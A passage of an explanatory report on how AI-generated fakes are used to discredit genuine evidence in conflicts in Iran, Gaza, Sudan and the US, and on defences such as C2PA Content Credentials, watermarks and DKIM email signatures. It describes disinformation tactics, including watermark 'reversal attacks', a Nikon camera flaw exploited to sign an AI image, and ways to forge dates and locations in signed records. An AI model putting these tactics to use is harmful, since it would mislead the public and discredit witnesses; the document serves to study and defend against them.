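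In the three days before the Evin strikes, the network had posted at least nine videos of Iranians supposedly shouting "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies. The researchers concluded that the accounts had manipulated at least some of them. These fakes may have helped the government they opposed, because once the report came out in October 2025, anyone who wanted to dismiss a genuine protest video could cite research on fake ones. ASL19's *Iran’s State Media Distorts New York Times’ Reporting* (2026) recounts a cruder version of the argument from March 2026, when a guest on state television falsely claimed that The New York Times had confessed that the January protests were a project of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. But nobody has shown that the people who dismissed the sitting protester had the network in mind, and few genuine users engaged with its posts.

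In another case, the authorities did exploit an opponent's fake. Early in 2026 the opposition broadcaster Iran International shared an AI-generated video that supposedly showed guards moving political prisoners to a Revolutionary Guards base to serve as human shields. The judiciary formally and correctly declared the video a fabrication. It then used the video to dismiss evidence of prisoner mistreatment in general as enemy psychological warfare, according to Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to document abuses (*The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic*, 2026).

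A similar fake appeared on 9 April. Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel activist in the United States, posted a picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran after the government's massacre of protesters in January. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify flagged it as AI within hours, partly because the shop signs were gibberish, and Yakoby deleted it. One human rights group has confirmed more than 6,700 deaths in the massacre. A woman in Tehran told Alimardani that she had watched cleaning crews wash blood from the streets near her home but hadn't dared to take a picture, because guards were searching phones. Genuine pictures are scarce, so one prominent fake matters more. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, argue that the fake gave the government a way to discredit all documentation of the massacre. This is an inference, since they quote no official who used the fake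 that way.

Later that month Donald Trump posted a collage of eight Iranian women and asked Iran's leaders not to harm them. Human rights groups had documented the arrest or disappearance of all eight, but somebody had retouched the genuine photographs, apparently with AI, until they looked artificial. The post included a claim that all eight were about to hang, although only one had a confirmed death sentence. Iran's judiciary called it fake news. Iran's embassy in South Africa then posted eight AI-generated women, with a caption asking Trump to save them too and thanking ChatGPT. The embassy both posted the AI pictures and stood to gain from the doubt, but it labelled them as AI and was mocking evidence that was already public.

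### Strike victims in Iran and Gaza

Doubt about images has also helped Iran's enemies. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a school in the southern city of Minab and killed about 170 people, most of them children. Preliminary investigations suggest the United States was responsible. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, opposition accounts abroad called it AI, but later checks showed it was genuine. PolitiFact reports that Iran's embassy in Austria posted an AI-generated picture of a child's bloodstained backpack. The embassy presumably wanted sympathy for the victims, but it gave sceptics a reason to doubt genuine pictures of them.

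After the photographer Erfan Kouchari took pictures of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March, an X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted "heatmaps" of them, along with chatbot answers, as proof that the pictures were probably AI-generated. In image forensics, a heatmap colours the parts of a picture that look irregular. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) reports that two specialists said these heatmaps didn't resemble real ones, and that one of them, İlke Demir, believed AI had made the heatmaps themselves. Kouchari published his originals beside the edited versions and predicted that it wouldn't help. A second photographer had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position, but this didn't stop the accusation.

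The heatmaps resemble the fake fact-checks of March 2022, except that AI probably did the work a video editor did then. The user clearly meant to discredit genuine evidence, unless they sincerely trusted a chatbot's output. But the pictures were already out, so the heatmaps were a reply to them rather than fakes planted in advance.

Kouchari's pictures had reached foreign newspapers through the French agency Abaca. Abaca had also passed on AI-generated pictures from an Iranian supplier, SalamPix, which *Der Spiegel*, DW and the Dutch broadcaster RTL then published. The Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 Iranian photographs. *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) describes one SalamPix fake that supposedly showed security forces firing at protesters on 8 January. There is no evidence that the Iranian state planted this fake in Western newsrooms to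 discredit the record of that massacre, though it would have been a good method. SalamPix also supplied a fake of missile damage in Tehran, which undermined evidence that favoured the state, and an agency that sells pictures has a commercial reason to invent dramatic ones.

One picture from Gaza comes closer to a fake made to be exposed. On 1 April 2024 Mahmoud Shalha photographed an injured man at Al-Shifa hospital, according to Tahaqaq's *Israeli accounts share the image of a manipulated victim*. Somebody then added a third leg to the picture. Posts blamed Hamas, called the extra leg a typical AI error and claimed this proved that pictures of wounded Gazans were fake. Shah (2024) found the same man, with two legs, in an Al Jazeera report. Whoever added the leg probably wanted viewers to notice it, though the edit may have begun as a cruel joke, since some posts called it a miracle. Nobody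 has identified the maker. Alimardani and Rigot say the maker used AI, but Shah says it was ordinary digital editing.

Other fakes purport to show the victims' side staging its evidence. In May 2025 an X account posted an AI-generated picture of women and children, apparently Palestinians, crying on demand for a cameraman. Schenk (2025) noted in *AI-Generated Image Shows Women And Children Crying On Demand For A Cameraman* that one of the group had an extra leg and that the camera wasn't pointing at them. AAP's *AI image pushes Bondi Beach attack conspiracy* describes an AI-generated picture of Arsen Ostrovsky, a survivor of the attack at Sydney's Bondi Beach, with a make-up artist and a film crew around him. Like the saucer photographs near Area 51, these pictures discredit genuine evidence only if people believe them. The Bondi picture came after the attack. The picture of the crying women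 and children could also discredit later footage, but nobody has shown who made it or whether that was the aim.

### Leaders who had to prove that they were alive

In March 2026 rumours spread online that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. He posted a "proof of life" video, but some people doubted that too. Alberto Fittarelli, who had led the research on the Israeli-backed network, said in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) that this "shows that the risk cuts both ways". No fake is known to have been planted beforehand to raise these doubts, although an Israeli-backed campaign had helped to make AI videos a familiar part of the conflict. When Syrian television showed Zainab al-Hosni alive in 2011, her family's recognition of her settled the matter, but a wartime leader may now be doubted even when people recognise him in a video.

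Sudan had a longer dispute of this kind. War broke out there in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. Army supporters claimed that he was dead and that AI had generated all the evidence that he was alive, although detection tools indicated otherwise. The Sudanese fact-checking organization Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after hearing claims that he was dead. Only 52.6% believed the video was real.

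Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, compared this with the reaction to two posts on X. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked recording of him, which was genuine, was AI-generated. He mentioned how easy it had become to imitate voices, "even those who are deceased", an apparent allusion to Hemedti. In March 2024 the Israeli presenter Jonny Gould shared an AI-generated recording of the army's leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, apparently ordering attacks on civilians. Mohamed took the most-liked comments on each post and sorted them by whether they trusted it, reading them through three times to keep the labels consistent:

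| | Ardol's false denial | Gould's AI recording |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 105 | 106 |
| Distrusted the post | 91.4% | 82.1% |
| Trusted the post | 1.9% | 9.4% |

Ardol's denial convinced about two commenters. Many of the others thought AI couldn't yet produce the inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices in the recording, while some pointed to Ardol's reputation. Of the reasons for distrusting Gould's post, 37% concerned his reputation and motives, and only 10.3% concerned AI. Some commenters accepted the fake recording of al-Burhan as genuine and defended what he seemed to say. Mohamed concludes that people judged mostly by their loyalties, which may not protect them from a fake that suits their side.

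The sample is too weak to show how Sudanese people in general would react. People who comment on X are probably more political than those who don't, and popular comments may differ from the rest. Nobody asked the commenters whether they believed the recordings, so Mohamed had to infer this from their comments. "Distrust" could also mean rejecting Gould's caption while believing his audio. Still, Ardol, an unpopular politician, failed almost completely with his claim about AI, while a similar claim about Hemedti, a hated commander, spread because many people wanted it to be true. This fits the German experiment, in which a denial worked for politicians the viewers didn't know, since Ardol's audience knew him well.

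### Sharpened pictures in the United States

In January 2026 federal immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. A genuine video shows him falling to his knees with a phone in his hand. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, 2026) reports that somebody used AI to sharpen a grainy frame, and some viewers thought the result showed a weapon. Days later a genuine video of an earlier encounter between Pretti and federal officers surfaced, and Poynter (2026) reports that many commenters insisted it was AI. The sharpened frame may have encouraged them to dismiss the video, but nobody has shown that it did. The frame's maker is unknown and may have wanted only a clearer picture, as amateur detectives did after other shootings.

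AI sharpening can discredit a genuine event even if it adds nothing misleading. During the war with Iran, a picture circulated of an American pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. It contained Google's invisible AI watermark and showed the pilot with only four fingers on each hand. The scene was probably real, because a video and satellite imagery supported it and AFP found an earlier, blurry version that appeared authentic. The watermark correctly indicated that AI had altered the popular version, but anyone who checked only that version could have wrongly concluded that the event never happened.

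The White House damaged its own credibility. After Trump had posted AI-altered images, journalists hesitated when he published a photograph of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, in handcuffs. Detection tools gave The New York Times little help in checking it. Later that month the White House shared a photograph of a protester arrested in Minneapolis that somebody had altered to add tears and darken her skin. Here the doubt hurt the party that had spread the fakes, whereas someone who plants a fake in advance wants to benefit from the doubt.

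### The search for a documented case

No published investigation appears to have shown that anyone made AI fakes before genuine evidence came out in order to discredit it. The cases from 2023 to 2026 compare as follows:

| Genuine evidence | Who made or spread the fakes | Who gained from the doubt | Same side? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos of Iranian protests | Probably Israel, among others | Iranian authorities | No | Side effect |
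| Reports on Iranian prisoners | An opposition broadcaster shared one | Iranian judiciary | No | Side effect |
| Photographs of eight Iranian women | Iran's embassy in South Africa | Iranian authorities | Yes | Documented, but open mockery after the event |
| Photographs of Niloofar Square | An anonymous X user | Supporters of the strikes | Probably | Purpose alleged; made after the event |
| Pictures of wounded Gazans | Unknown | People who deny the injuries | Probably | Alleged; possibly no AI |
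| Netanyahu's video | No known fake | His enemies | No planter known | Side effect |
| Videos of Hemedti | No known fake | Army supporters | No planter known | Side effect |
| Videos of Alex Pretti | Unknown | Unclear | No sign of it | Side effect |

The elements of the tactic have all appeared, but in different cases. At Evin, the fake came before the genuine footage. The South African embassy posted fakes and also gained from doubt. The maker of the heatmaps wanted people to reject real photographs. The Russian operators whom OpenAI exposed in October 2026 forged leaks, but they wanted people to believe the leaks.

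No case has been documented partly because fact-checkers usually stop once they have established whether a picture is genuine, which is what readers urgently need to know. Schenk, checking the picture of the crying women, named the account that posted it but didn't investigate who made it or why. Sometimes fact-checkers can't tell whether footage is genuine. In June 2025 Iranian state media circulated a video of a strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. The strike and its civilian victims were real, but some specialists found signs of AI in the video, while BBC Verify and Hany Farid found nothing conclusive. Nobody can say whether a planted fake discredited genuine evidence without knowing which is genuine.

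Some attempts may not have come to light yet. The Area 51 photographs took some forty years to surface, and cheap, realistic AI video is only a few years old. If there had been 30 attempts, each with a 10% chance of coming to light within three years, the chance that all of them stayed hidden would be only about 4%, so finding none would suggest that the tactic is rare. If each had a 2% chance, the chance that all stayed hidden would be about 55%, and finding none would be only weak evidence that the tactic is rare. The 2% figure is probably closer for a state agency that runs a model on its own computers, and the 10% figure for a campaign team with talkative staff.

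The cases show that people call genuine recordings AI even when nobody has planted a fake. Most of the doubt in Iran and Sudan came from people who already distrusted the source or hated the person in the recording. Someone planting a fake might still get better results by choosing its timing and subject, but it would have to compete with fakes that other people make for money. Bad-faith actors could also exploit those fakes without making any themselves. In *AI demonstration videos distort reality at a time of genuine global protests*, one expert told AAP that the creators of AI protest videos were hoping to cash in on the news, and that bad-faith actors "could" also use the videos to "prove" that real footage was fake.

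## Signed records of origin in cameras and files

After an X user claimed that Erfan Kouchari's photographs of Niloofar Square were AI-generated, Kouchari published his originals, but the accusation had already spread. A signed record of origin is made when the photograph is taken, so the proof exists before any accusation. The main system is Content Credentials, an open standard developed by the industry coalition C2PA, whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Someone planting a fake can imitate the subject and style of a genuine photograph, but can't add the photographer's signature without stealing a signing key or getting a camera to sign the fake.

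### Making and checking a record

The process has five steps:

1. The camera or program writes a manifest, a list of statements about the file, such as which device made it, when and where.
2. It calculates a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the contents, and puts it in the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number stored in the device or on a server. A certificate links the key to a company, and a separate service may certify the time.
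4. If somebody edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a signed description of the change.
5. The viewer's software, called a validator, checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones. It then hashes the file again and compares the two hashes.

Suppose a news agency signs a photograph of a bombed school. If somebody adds a tank to the picture, the hashes won't match, and the validator will report a problem. But if somebody deletes the whole manifest, the validator will have nothing to check. C2PA acknowledges in its security notes that the design doesn't protect against complete removal.

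A valid record proves that the file and the signed statements haven't changed since signing. It can't reveal events that nobody recorded or show that the scene was real, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out. A camera would sign both a picture of the film actor's mannequin and a picture of a body in Bucha. The signed statements are only as reliable as the signer, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA.

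Signatures make it more expensive to plant fakes. Without them, a government can generate three false clips of an event for a few dollars each. If viewers expect clips to carry a phone's signature, the government has to stage the scenes in front of real phones or break into the signing process, so it loses most of the savings from AI.

Signed records also help a source when someone puts its name on a fake. If an activist group signs everything it publishes, it can point out that the fake has no signature. Doubters may reply that the group would leave its own forgeries unsigned, but it would have good reason to sign any forgery it wanted people to believe. The news outlets whose names appear on hundreds of Russian fakes could make the same argument, though it would reach only people who check.

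Some organisations may prefer not to sign internal documents. If a campaign keeps decoys among its files, signing only the genuine ones would show a thief which to keep, and signing the decoys too would make its signature less reliable as evidence that a file is genuine. A company that signs its memos also finds it harder to call a leaked one fake.

### Watermarks and the marks of AI

An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes in a picture or recording that special software can read. Unlike a manifest, it can survive a screenshot. But the common watermarks mark the output of AI generators, so finding one shows that AI made or altered the file. A file without one may still be fake, because the generator may not add watermarks or somebody may have removed it. Young and colleagues cite methods that remove nearly all watermarks with little loss of quality.

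A watermark can help show that a recording is genuine only if it leads to a signed record, for example by carrying the number of a manifest stored on a server. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and a looser kind of file matching. Only 20 justified high confidence about a file's origin, and all 20 depended on a signed manifest whose hash matched the file.

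Marks that identify AI content can also be used to discredit genuine pictures. In what Young and colleagues call a reversal attack, someone uploads a real photograph to an AI tool and makes a trivial edit, and the tool accurately marks the result as AI-modified. A crude checker reports only that the picture contains AI, as could have happened with the sharpened picture of the American pilot in Kuwait. A better checker would show the original beside the edited version and highlight the changed area.

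Someone who has a copy of a damaging photograph and expects a newspaper to publish it could use this attack in advance, by asking an AI tool to alter a patch of sky and posting the marked version first. Once the newspaper published the original, the planter's supporters could use Google's or OpenAI's own software as supposed proof that the picture was AI. Nobody seems to have documented such a case. The best defence is a signature on the original, which Young and colleagues consider the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real file is fake.

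### Cameras, generators and platforms

The Leica M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera with Content Credentials. Young and colleagues also list models from Canon and Nikon, and Google's Pixel 10 phone. C2PA (2025) designed the standard for voluntary adoption, and most photographs still have no signed record of origin.

Wu and colleagues report that OpenAI's current image model, GPT Image 2.5, attaches both Content Credentials and an invisible watermark to its images. But anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 and run it privately, where no company can enforce such marking.

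Signed records are most vulnerable between the camera or generator and the viewer. Wu and colleagues note that screenshots, format conversion and re-encoding by platforms can all strip them. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested how well platforms use signals like these to label AI content. In October 2025 it published 516 AI-made posts on five platforms, which labeled only 169, about a third.

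Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. All the platforms except Instagram had improved, but Indicator found that labelling still depended on the tool, the device used for uploading and the platform.

Some of the gaps come from the generators. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI in the March test. Images from Meta's AI, which is identified in a different metadata field, sometimes got a label on Instagram but not on LinkedIn, TikTok or YouTube. Meta is on C2PA's steering committee, yet it didn't seem to be adding Content Credentials to these images.

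TikTok says it has labelled over 3 billion videos as AI-generated, according to Make Influence, a marketing site. That total includes labels that users added themselves, and nobody can calculate a success rate from it without knowing how many AI videos went unlabelled. Indicator's percentages are more informative, but they concern AI content. They don't measure how often a genuine photograph keeps its camera's record on the same platforms, which matters more for victims of planted fakes.

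### Legal duties to mark AI content

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, as far as is technically feasible. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment passed that summer gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply for generators already on the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

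California's AI Transparency Act takes effect in stages, which Young and colleagues set out:

| From | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of AI generators | Put a hidden mark in all output, offer users a visible one, and give the public a tool that detects the marks |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect records that follow an established standard, show users what they reveal, and keep them where feasible |
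| January 2027 | Sites that host generators for others | Not knowingly offer a generator that leaves out the marks |
| January 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders sold in the state | Let users add a record of origin to what they capture |

The first duty and the EU's do little for genuine evidence. They make honest and careless users of AI easier to identify, but someone planting a fake can use an already downloaded model. The platform duty could matter more, because it would let a photographer's record of origin reach the public.

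Young and colleagues worry about how platforms will comply with California's law, which covers ordinary unsigned metadata as well as signed records. Anyone can edit unsigned metadata, so if platforms display it alongside signed records, somebody could change the date on a genuine picture of a new atrocity and have the platform present it as old. Young and colleagues also say that current technology cannot make marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as the law puts it.

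### When the records fail

Nikon (2025) launched a signing service for its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025 to make images more credible. Eight days later it confirmed a flaw that photographer Adam Horshack had found. He first got the camera to sign a picture that a camera without credentials had taken. Then he generated an AI image of a pug flying an airliner, converted it to Nikon's own file format, and used the camera's multiple-exposure mode to get it signed. This produced an exact digital copy of the AI image with a valid signature.

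Nikon suspended the service and announced that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. This covered honest work as well as Horshack's pug image, so everyone who had used the service lost their proof of origin. In a notice that PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reproduces, Nikon told customers that their images' credentials "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

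By default, many validators didn't check whether a company had revoked a certificate, so they went on accepting the pug image. Months later, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid while another reported it as invalid, and that neither showed the revocation.

Horshack wanted Nikon to fix the flaw, but someone planting fakes could use the same trick to discredit a camera. If they expected damaging pictures from photographers who use a particular model, they could get a camera of that model to sign an obvious fake and publicise it, which would be enough to raise doubts about every genuine picture from that model.

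Golaszewski and colleagues, who include researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and at the US National Security Agency, carried out what they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard. They found these other weaknesses:

- **Dates.** The signed part of the file doesn't refer to the trusted timestamp, so an attacker can replace it. Validators then show the new date without any warning.
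- **Places.** Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the GPS location outside the part of the file that the signature protects. The researchers inserted a false location, and a validator displayed it.
- **Expiry.** A file from a pilot by Arizona's secretary of state, whose office oversees elections, passed validation in January 2025. A year later it failed, although nobody had changed it. US law requires election officials to keep federal election records for 22 months.
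- **Certification.** C2PA certifies products largely on their makers' own reports, without examining the source code.

Flaws in signed records, or in the validators that check them, could help someone discredit genuine evidence. A false date can make a new photograph of an airstrike look old, and a false location can make the strike appear to have happened in another country. When two validators disagree, each side can cite the one it prefers. An official video that fails validation may look worse than one with no record, because a failed check suggests tampering.

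Golaszewski and colleagues show what an attacker could do but don't estimate how often anyone has done it. Some of the weaknesses can be fixed. The Pixel 10 Pro and the January 2026 version of the standard adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, though the April version addressed none of the remaining concerns. The January version also lets a certificate show how secure the signing device is, which Young and colleagues consider essential because an ordinary offline camera can't justify high confidence. Until C2PA fixes the remaining problems, Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on Content Credentials for journalism or legal evidence, two of the areas where a planted fake can do the most harm.

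### Genuine files without a record

Even a perfect signing system would make unsigned evidence less believable. In the earlier formula, π was the share of fakes, f the share of genuine recordings that a check wrongly rejects, and s the share of fakes that it catches. Let c be the share of genuine recordings that carry a valid record, and assume that no fake carries one. For a recording that has no record but passes the check, the chance of being genuine becomes

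(1−π)(1−f)(1−c) / [(1−π)(1−f)(1−c) + π(1−s)]

Suppose 300 of 1,000 recordings are fake, and a check for fakes rejects 5% of genuine recordings and catches 90% of fakes. Then 665 genuine recordings and 30 fakes pass. If no recordings are signed, one that passes has a 96% chance of being genuine. If 90% of the genuine recordings carry a signed record of origin and none of the fakes do, about 67 genuine recordings and 30 fakes pass without one. An unsigned recording that passes then has a 69% chance of being genuine.

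| Share of genuine recordings with a valid record | Check catches 90% of fakes | Check catches 50% of fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 82% |
| 50% | 92% | 69% |
| 90% | 69% | 31% |
| 99% | 18% | 4% |

If the check is good, the chance that an unsigned recording is genuine falls by only four percentage points as the first half of genuine recordings gain a signed record, but by 51 points as the share with one rises from 90% to 99%. Unsigned evidence therefore loses little credibility while the technology is rare, but would lose a great deal once nearly everyone used it.

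Here c is the share of genuine recordings that reach the viewer with their signed record intact. If cameras sign 90% of genuine recordings but platforms strip two thirds of the records, c is 30%, and an unsigned recording that passes the good check is still 94% likely to be genuine. Platforms that preserved more records would therefore help signed evidence but make unsigned evidence less credible.

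In a town where only 5% of phones can sign, a missing record is almost no evidence that a clip is fake, and viewers should still be about 95% confident that an unsigned clip is genuine if it passes the good check. A viewer in a country where 90% of phones sign may overlook this and, judging by the rate at home, be only 69% confident in the same clip.

The formula also assumes that nobody can get a fake signed. Suppose 10% of genuine recordings carry a record, and planters get valid records for 5% of fakes. Among the same 1,000 recordings, 70 genuine recordings and 15 fakes would then be signed, so a signed recording would have only about an 82% chance of being genuine before any other check. Faults like Nikon's do the most harm early on, when there are few genuine signatures to outnumber the false ones.

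### Who pays for the doubt

Relying on signed records of origin first disadvantages witnesses with old phones. Cameras that can sign footage are mostly recent and expensive, and people filming a massacre or a police shooting use whatever they have. Some bills would require government agencies to sign everything they publish. After a disputed shooting, the police video would then have a signed record and a bystander's clip might not, although a signature doesn't make the police account true.

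WITNESS (2025) argues that viewers shouldn't automatically discredit material without a verifiable record. Young and colleagues agree, and expect people to grow more sceptical of unsigned files as signed ones become common. Many validators now return nothing for unsigned files, and they suggest that validators might eventually display a message that the file's origin can't be established. The message would be accurate, but someone who already dislikes the witness may take it as a finding that the file is fake.

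Signed records can make anonymous sources more credible but also put them at risk. Masud Piyahu received a 10-year prison sentence for filming the sitting protester in Tehran. A signed record of the time, place and phone would have made his video harder to dismiss, but it could also have helped convict him. The C2PA standard doesn't require a name and leaves the details of identity to separate specifications. Still, the time, place and type of phone can identify someone when few people were on the street. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* examines the records as a new source of data for others to store and use.

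Protecting users can weaken the record. C2PA lets devices leave details such as location outside the signature so that users can remove them later. Because the location was unsigned, Golaszewski and colleagues were able to insert a false one. They propose extra signatures that would allow these details to be removed but not replaced.

A leaker can also give the file to a newspaper or human rights group, which removes the identifying details, checks the file and signs it in its own name. The standard allows signing after the event. Viewers must then trust the organisation rather than the device, so someone planting fakes can go back to attacking the organisation's reputation, although an organisation with a long record is harder to discredit than an unknown individual.

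### The eyeWitness app

The eyeWitness to Atrocities app, which the International Bar Association launched in 2015, works in a similar way. The organisation behind it is separate from WITNESS. The app runs on ordinary Android phones and records when and where the user filmed, without letting the user change those details. It hashes each file at capture and again on upload, to show that nobody altered it in between. A secure server keeps the master copy and a log of everyone who opens it, so the proof doesn't depend on social media platforms keeping the footage. The footage doesn't appear in the phone's gallery, which gives users some protection if a soldier searches the phone.

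Its best-known case concerned attacks on two villages in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. In May 2012 fighters from the FDLR, a rebel militia, killed 14 people in Lumenje. Nine days later they murdered about 30 in Kamananga. On 21 September 2018 a military court convicted two of the militia's commanders of murder and torture as crimes against humanity and sentenced them to life in prison. According to *New technology used in Congolese trial for first time*, they also had to pay compensation, including $25,000 for each murder victim.

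The app didn't record the attacks. According to WITNESS's *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo*, one of the victims' lawyers filmed mass graves in July 2017, five years after the killings, and the court saw an extract. So the footage could support testimony that people had died and were buried there, but it couldn't show who had killed them.

Opinions differ on how much the footage contributed to the convictions. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Pro Bono Project Leads to Crimes Against Humanity Ruling in the DRC* (2018) calls it "central to the convictions", but the law firm had helped the project since it began. *Mass atrocities?*, a later article on the news site JusticeInfo, says that nobody could tell how the footage had contributed, because the full written judgment wasn't available. In Just Security's *Incorporating Digital Technology in the Investigation of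 International Crimes*, international lawyers who worked on the case call such images potentially crucial, but say that photographs and video alone will never secure a conviction.

The footage probably strengthened a case that also rested on other evidence. The verdict is a milestone because no court had previously admitted images from the app. It is a weak test of resistance to planted fakes, since none of these accounts mentions the defence calling the images fake or anyone circulating false ones.

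More recently, lawyers have used the app's footage in four Ukrainian cases, three over compensation for damaged commercial property in Kharkiv and one over a tax decision. The International Bar Association's *Ukrainian court cases rely on footage captured with the IBA-founded eyeWitness* presents the cases as a success but doesn't report the rulings or how much weight the judges gave the footage. By then, users in Ukraine had submitted more than 55,000 photographs, videos and audio recordings. Four cases is few by comparison, although war crimes prosecutions can take many years, as the Congolese one did.

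The lawyer who filmed the graves in 2017 had training and was on a planned visit, but most people who happen to witness a killing will use the camera app that came with their phone.

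## Checking disputed material after it appears

Few witnesses digitally sign their recordings, but mail providers sign most people's email without their knowing. The providers use a standard called DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), designed to stop spammers from forging a sender's address. As a side effect, anyone who obtains a leaked email can often show years later that nobody has altered it.

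Specter, Park and Green, in *KeyForge*, describe the process:

1. The sender's mail provider generates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of addresses.
2. For each outgoing email, the provider's server calculates a hash of the text and of details such as the sender and date. It signs the hash with the private key and puts the signature in the email's header, which most people never look at.
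3. The receiving server looks up the public key and checks that the signature matches the message.

The signature stays in the mailbox after delivery, so a thief who copies the mailbox also gets proof that its contents are genuine.

In Errata Security's *Politifact* (2016), the security researcher Robert Graham ran the check on an email that WikiLeaks had published from the account of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. The signature was valid. When Graham changed the year in the date from 2015 to 2016, the check failed. He offered one bitcoin, then worth about $600, to anyone who could alter the email without making the check fail.

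A valid signature shows that the sender's mail server handled exactly this message, but not who typed it. Someone with a stolen password can send an email from the account, and the server will sign it. A reader of Graham's post asked whether Gmail checks the date that the sender's own software writes. If it doesn't, a hacker could send a backdated email from a stolen account and have Google sign it. If Macron's staff emailed false documents from one campaign account to another as decoys, their provider probably signed those emails too.

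Some old signatures are weak evidence. In 2012 Google and several other companies were still signing with keys so short that an attacker could crack them within hours on rented computers. Google then switched to much longer keys. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University and a co-author of *KeyForge*, recounts this on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2020).

### How much of a leak the signatures can verify

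After Podesta's emails came out in the last weeks of the 2016 election, people named in them cast doubt on them. One email suggested that Clinton had chosen Tim Kaine as her running mate a year early. Carroll (2016), in *Are the Clinton WikiLeaks emails doctored, or are they authentic?*, quotes Kaine's answer that either somebody had doctored it or the sender was misinformed. Graham's check ruled out doctoring but couldn't show whether the sender was misinformed. Donna Brazile, who then led the Democratic National Committee, said outright that an email showing she had passed on a debate question in advance was "doctored". Its signature was valid, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Digital Security Test Shows Podesta Emails UNALTERED By Wikileaks*.

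The foundation, which is linked to a conservative website, ran the check on nearly 23,000 of the emails. About a quarter passed, a quarter failed, and half had no checkable signature. An email can fail because someone tampered with it, but also because the provider has since changed its keys, or because a virus filter or an attachment altered the formatting. Some of the failed messages were advertisements from the shoe shop Foot Locker, which a forger would have had little reason to alter. The foundation was not neutral, but WikiLeaks had posted the raw files, so anyone could repeat the test.

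WikiLeaks ran the same check on the Macron leak after France's 2017 election. Fortune (2017) reports that WikiLeaks verified 21,075 of the 71,848 emails, or 29%. The smaller number is sometimes wrongly given as the size of the whole leak. WikiLeaks posted the other 50,000 or so "for context", according to VOA's *Wikileaks Publishes 20,000 Leaked Emails from Macron’s Campaign*. The check came 87 days after the leak, when Macron had been president for eleven weeks. Lawfare had published a smaller check soon after the vote, using the signatures on Uber receipts. The signatures showed whose mailboxes the hackers had entered and that they hadn't invented the whole archive.

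An earlier check might have mattered to the campaign's own staff. The campaign claimed that the genuine email about layoffs was fake, but if the email carried a valid signature, anyone with the raw file could have disproved that claim within minutes.

The case of the laptop of Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son, shows how much verification depends on having the raw files. In October 2020 the New York Post published emails from it as PDFs. Errata Security (2020) pointed out that whoever could print the emails could also save them in their original form, which anyone with minimal computer skills could then check. Robert Graham of Errata Security later received one email, from 2015, and verified it, but this did not show whether the others were genuine.

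The Washington Post obtained a portable drive that supposedly held the laptop's contents and gave it to Green and another security expert, Jake Williams. According to the newspaper's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022), they verified nearly 22,000 of almost 129,000 emails, or 17%. They found no clear evidence of tampering elsewhere, but careless handling had made some of the files needed to detect it unusable. Williams could authenticate fewer than 10% of the drive's 286,000 files, according to Post reporting quoted in emptywheel's *What that Report Purportedly Authenticating the “Hunter Biden” “Laptop” Really Said* (2022). Other copies of the data were probably worse. CBS News notes reports that some appeared to have had material added after April 2019.

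Some Democrats had suggested that the Russian government planted false material in the data. The signatures rule out alteration of the 22,000 emails, which included messages about a Chinese energy company that paid Hunter Biden nearly $5 million, but they don't show whether the other 107,000 were altered. The Post therefore used an email only if its signature was valid or it was confirmed by outside evidence such as bank documents, another recipient's copy, or Swedish government records about an office Biden had rented.

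Bloomberg's reporters went further in 2025 with thousands of emails to and from Jeffrey Epstein, the disgraced financier:

1. They checked the signatures. About 45% of the messages from 2013 to 2022 passed, rising from about 20% for 2013 to nearly two thirds for 2020 as more providers adopted DKIM.
2. For emails they couldn't check this way, they read the headers, where receiving servers had recorded the results of their own checks. Fewer than 1% of those checks had failed, and the reporters found no foul play in the failures.
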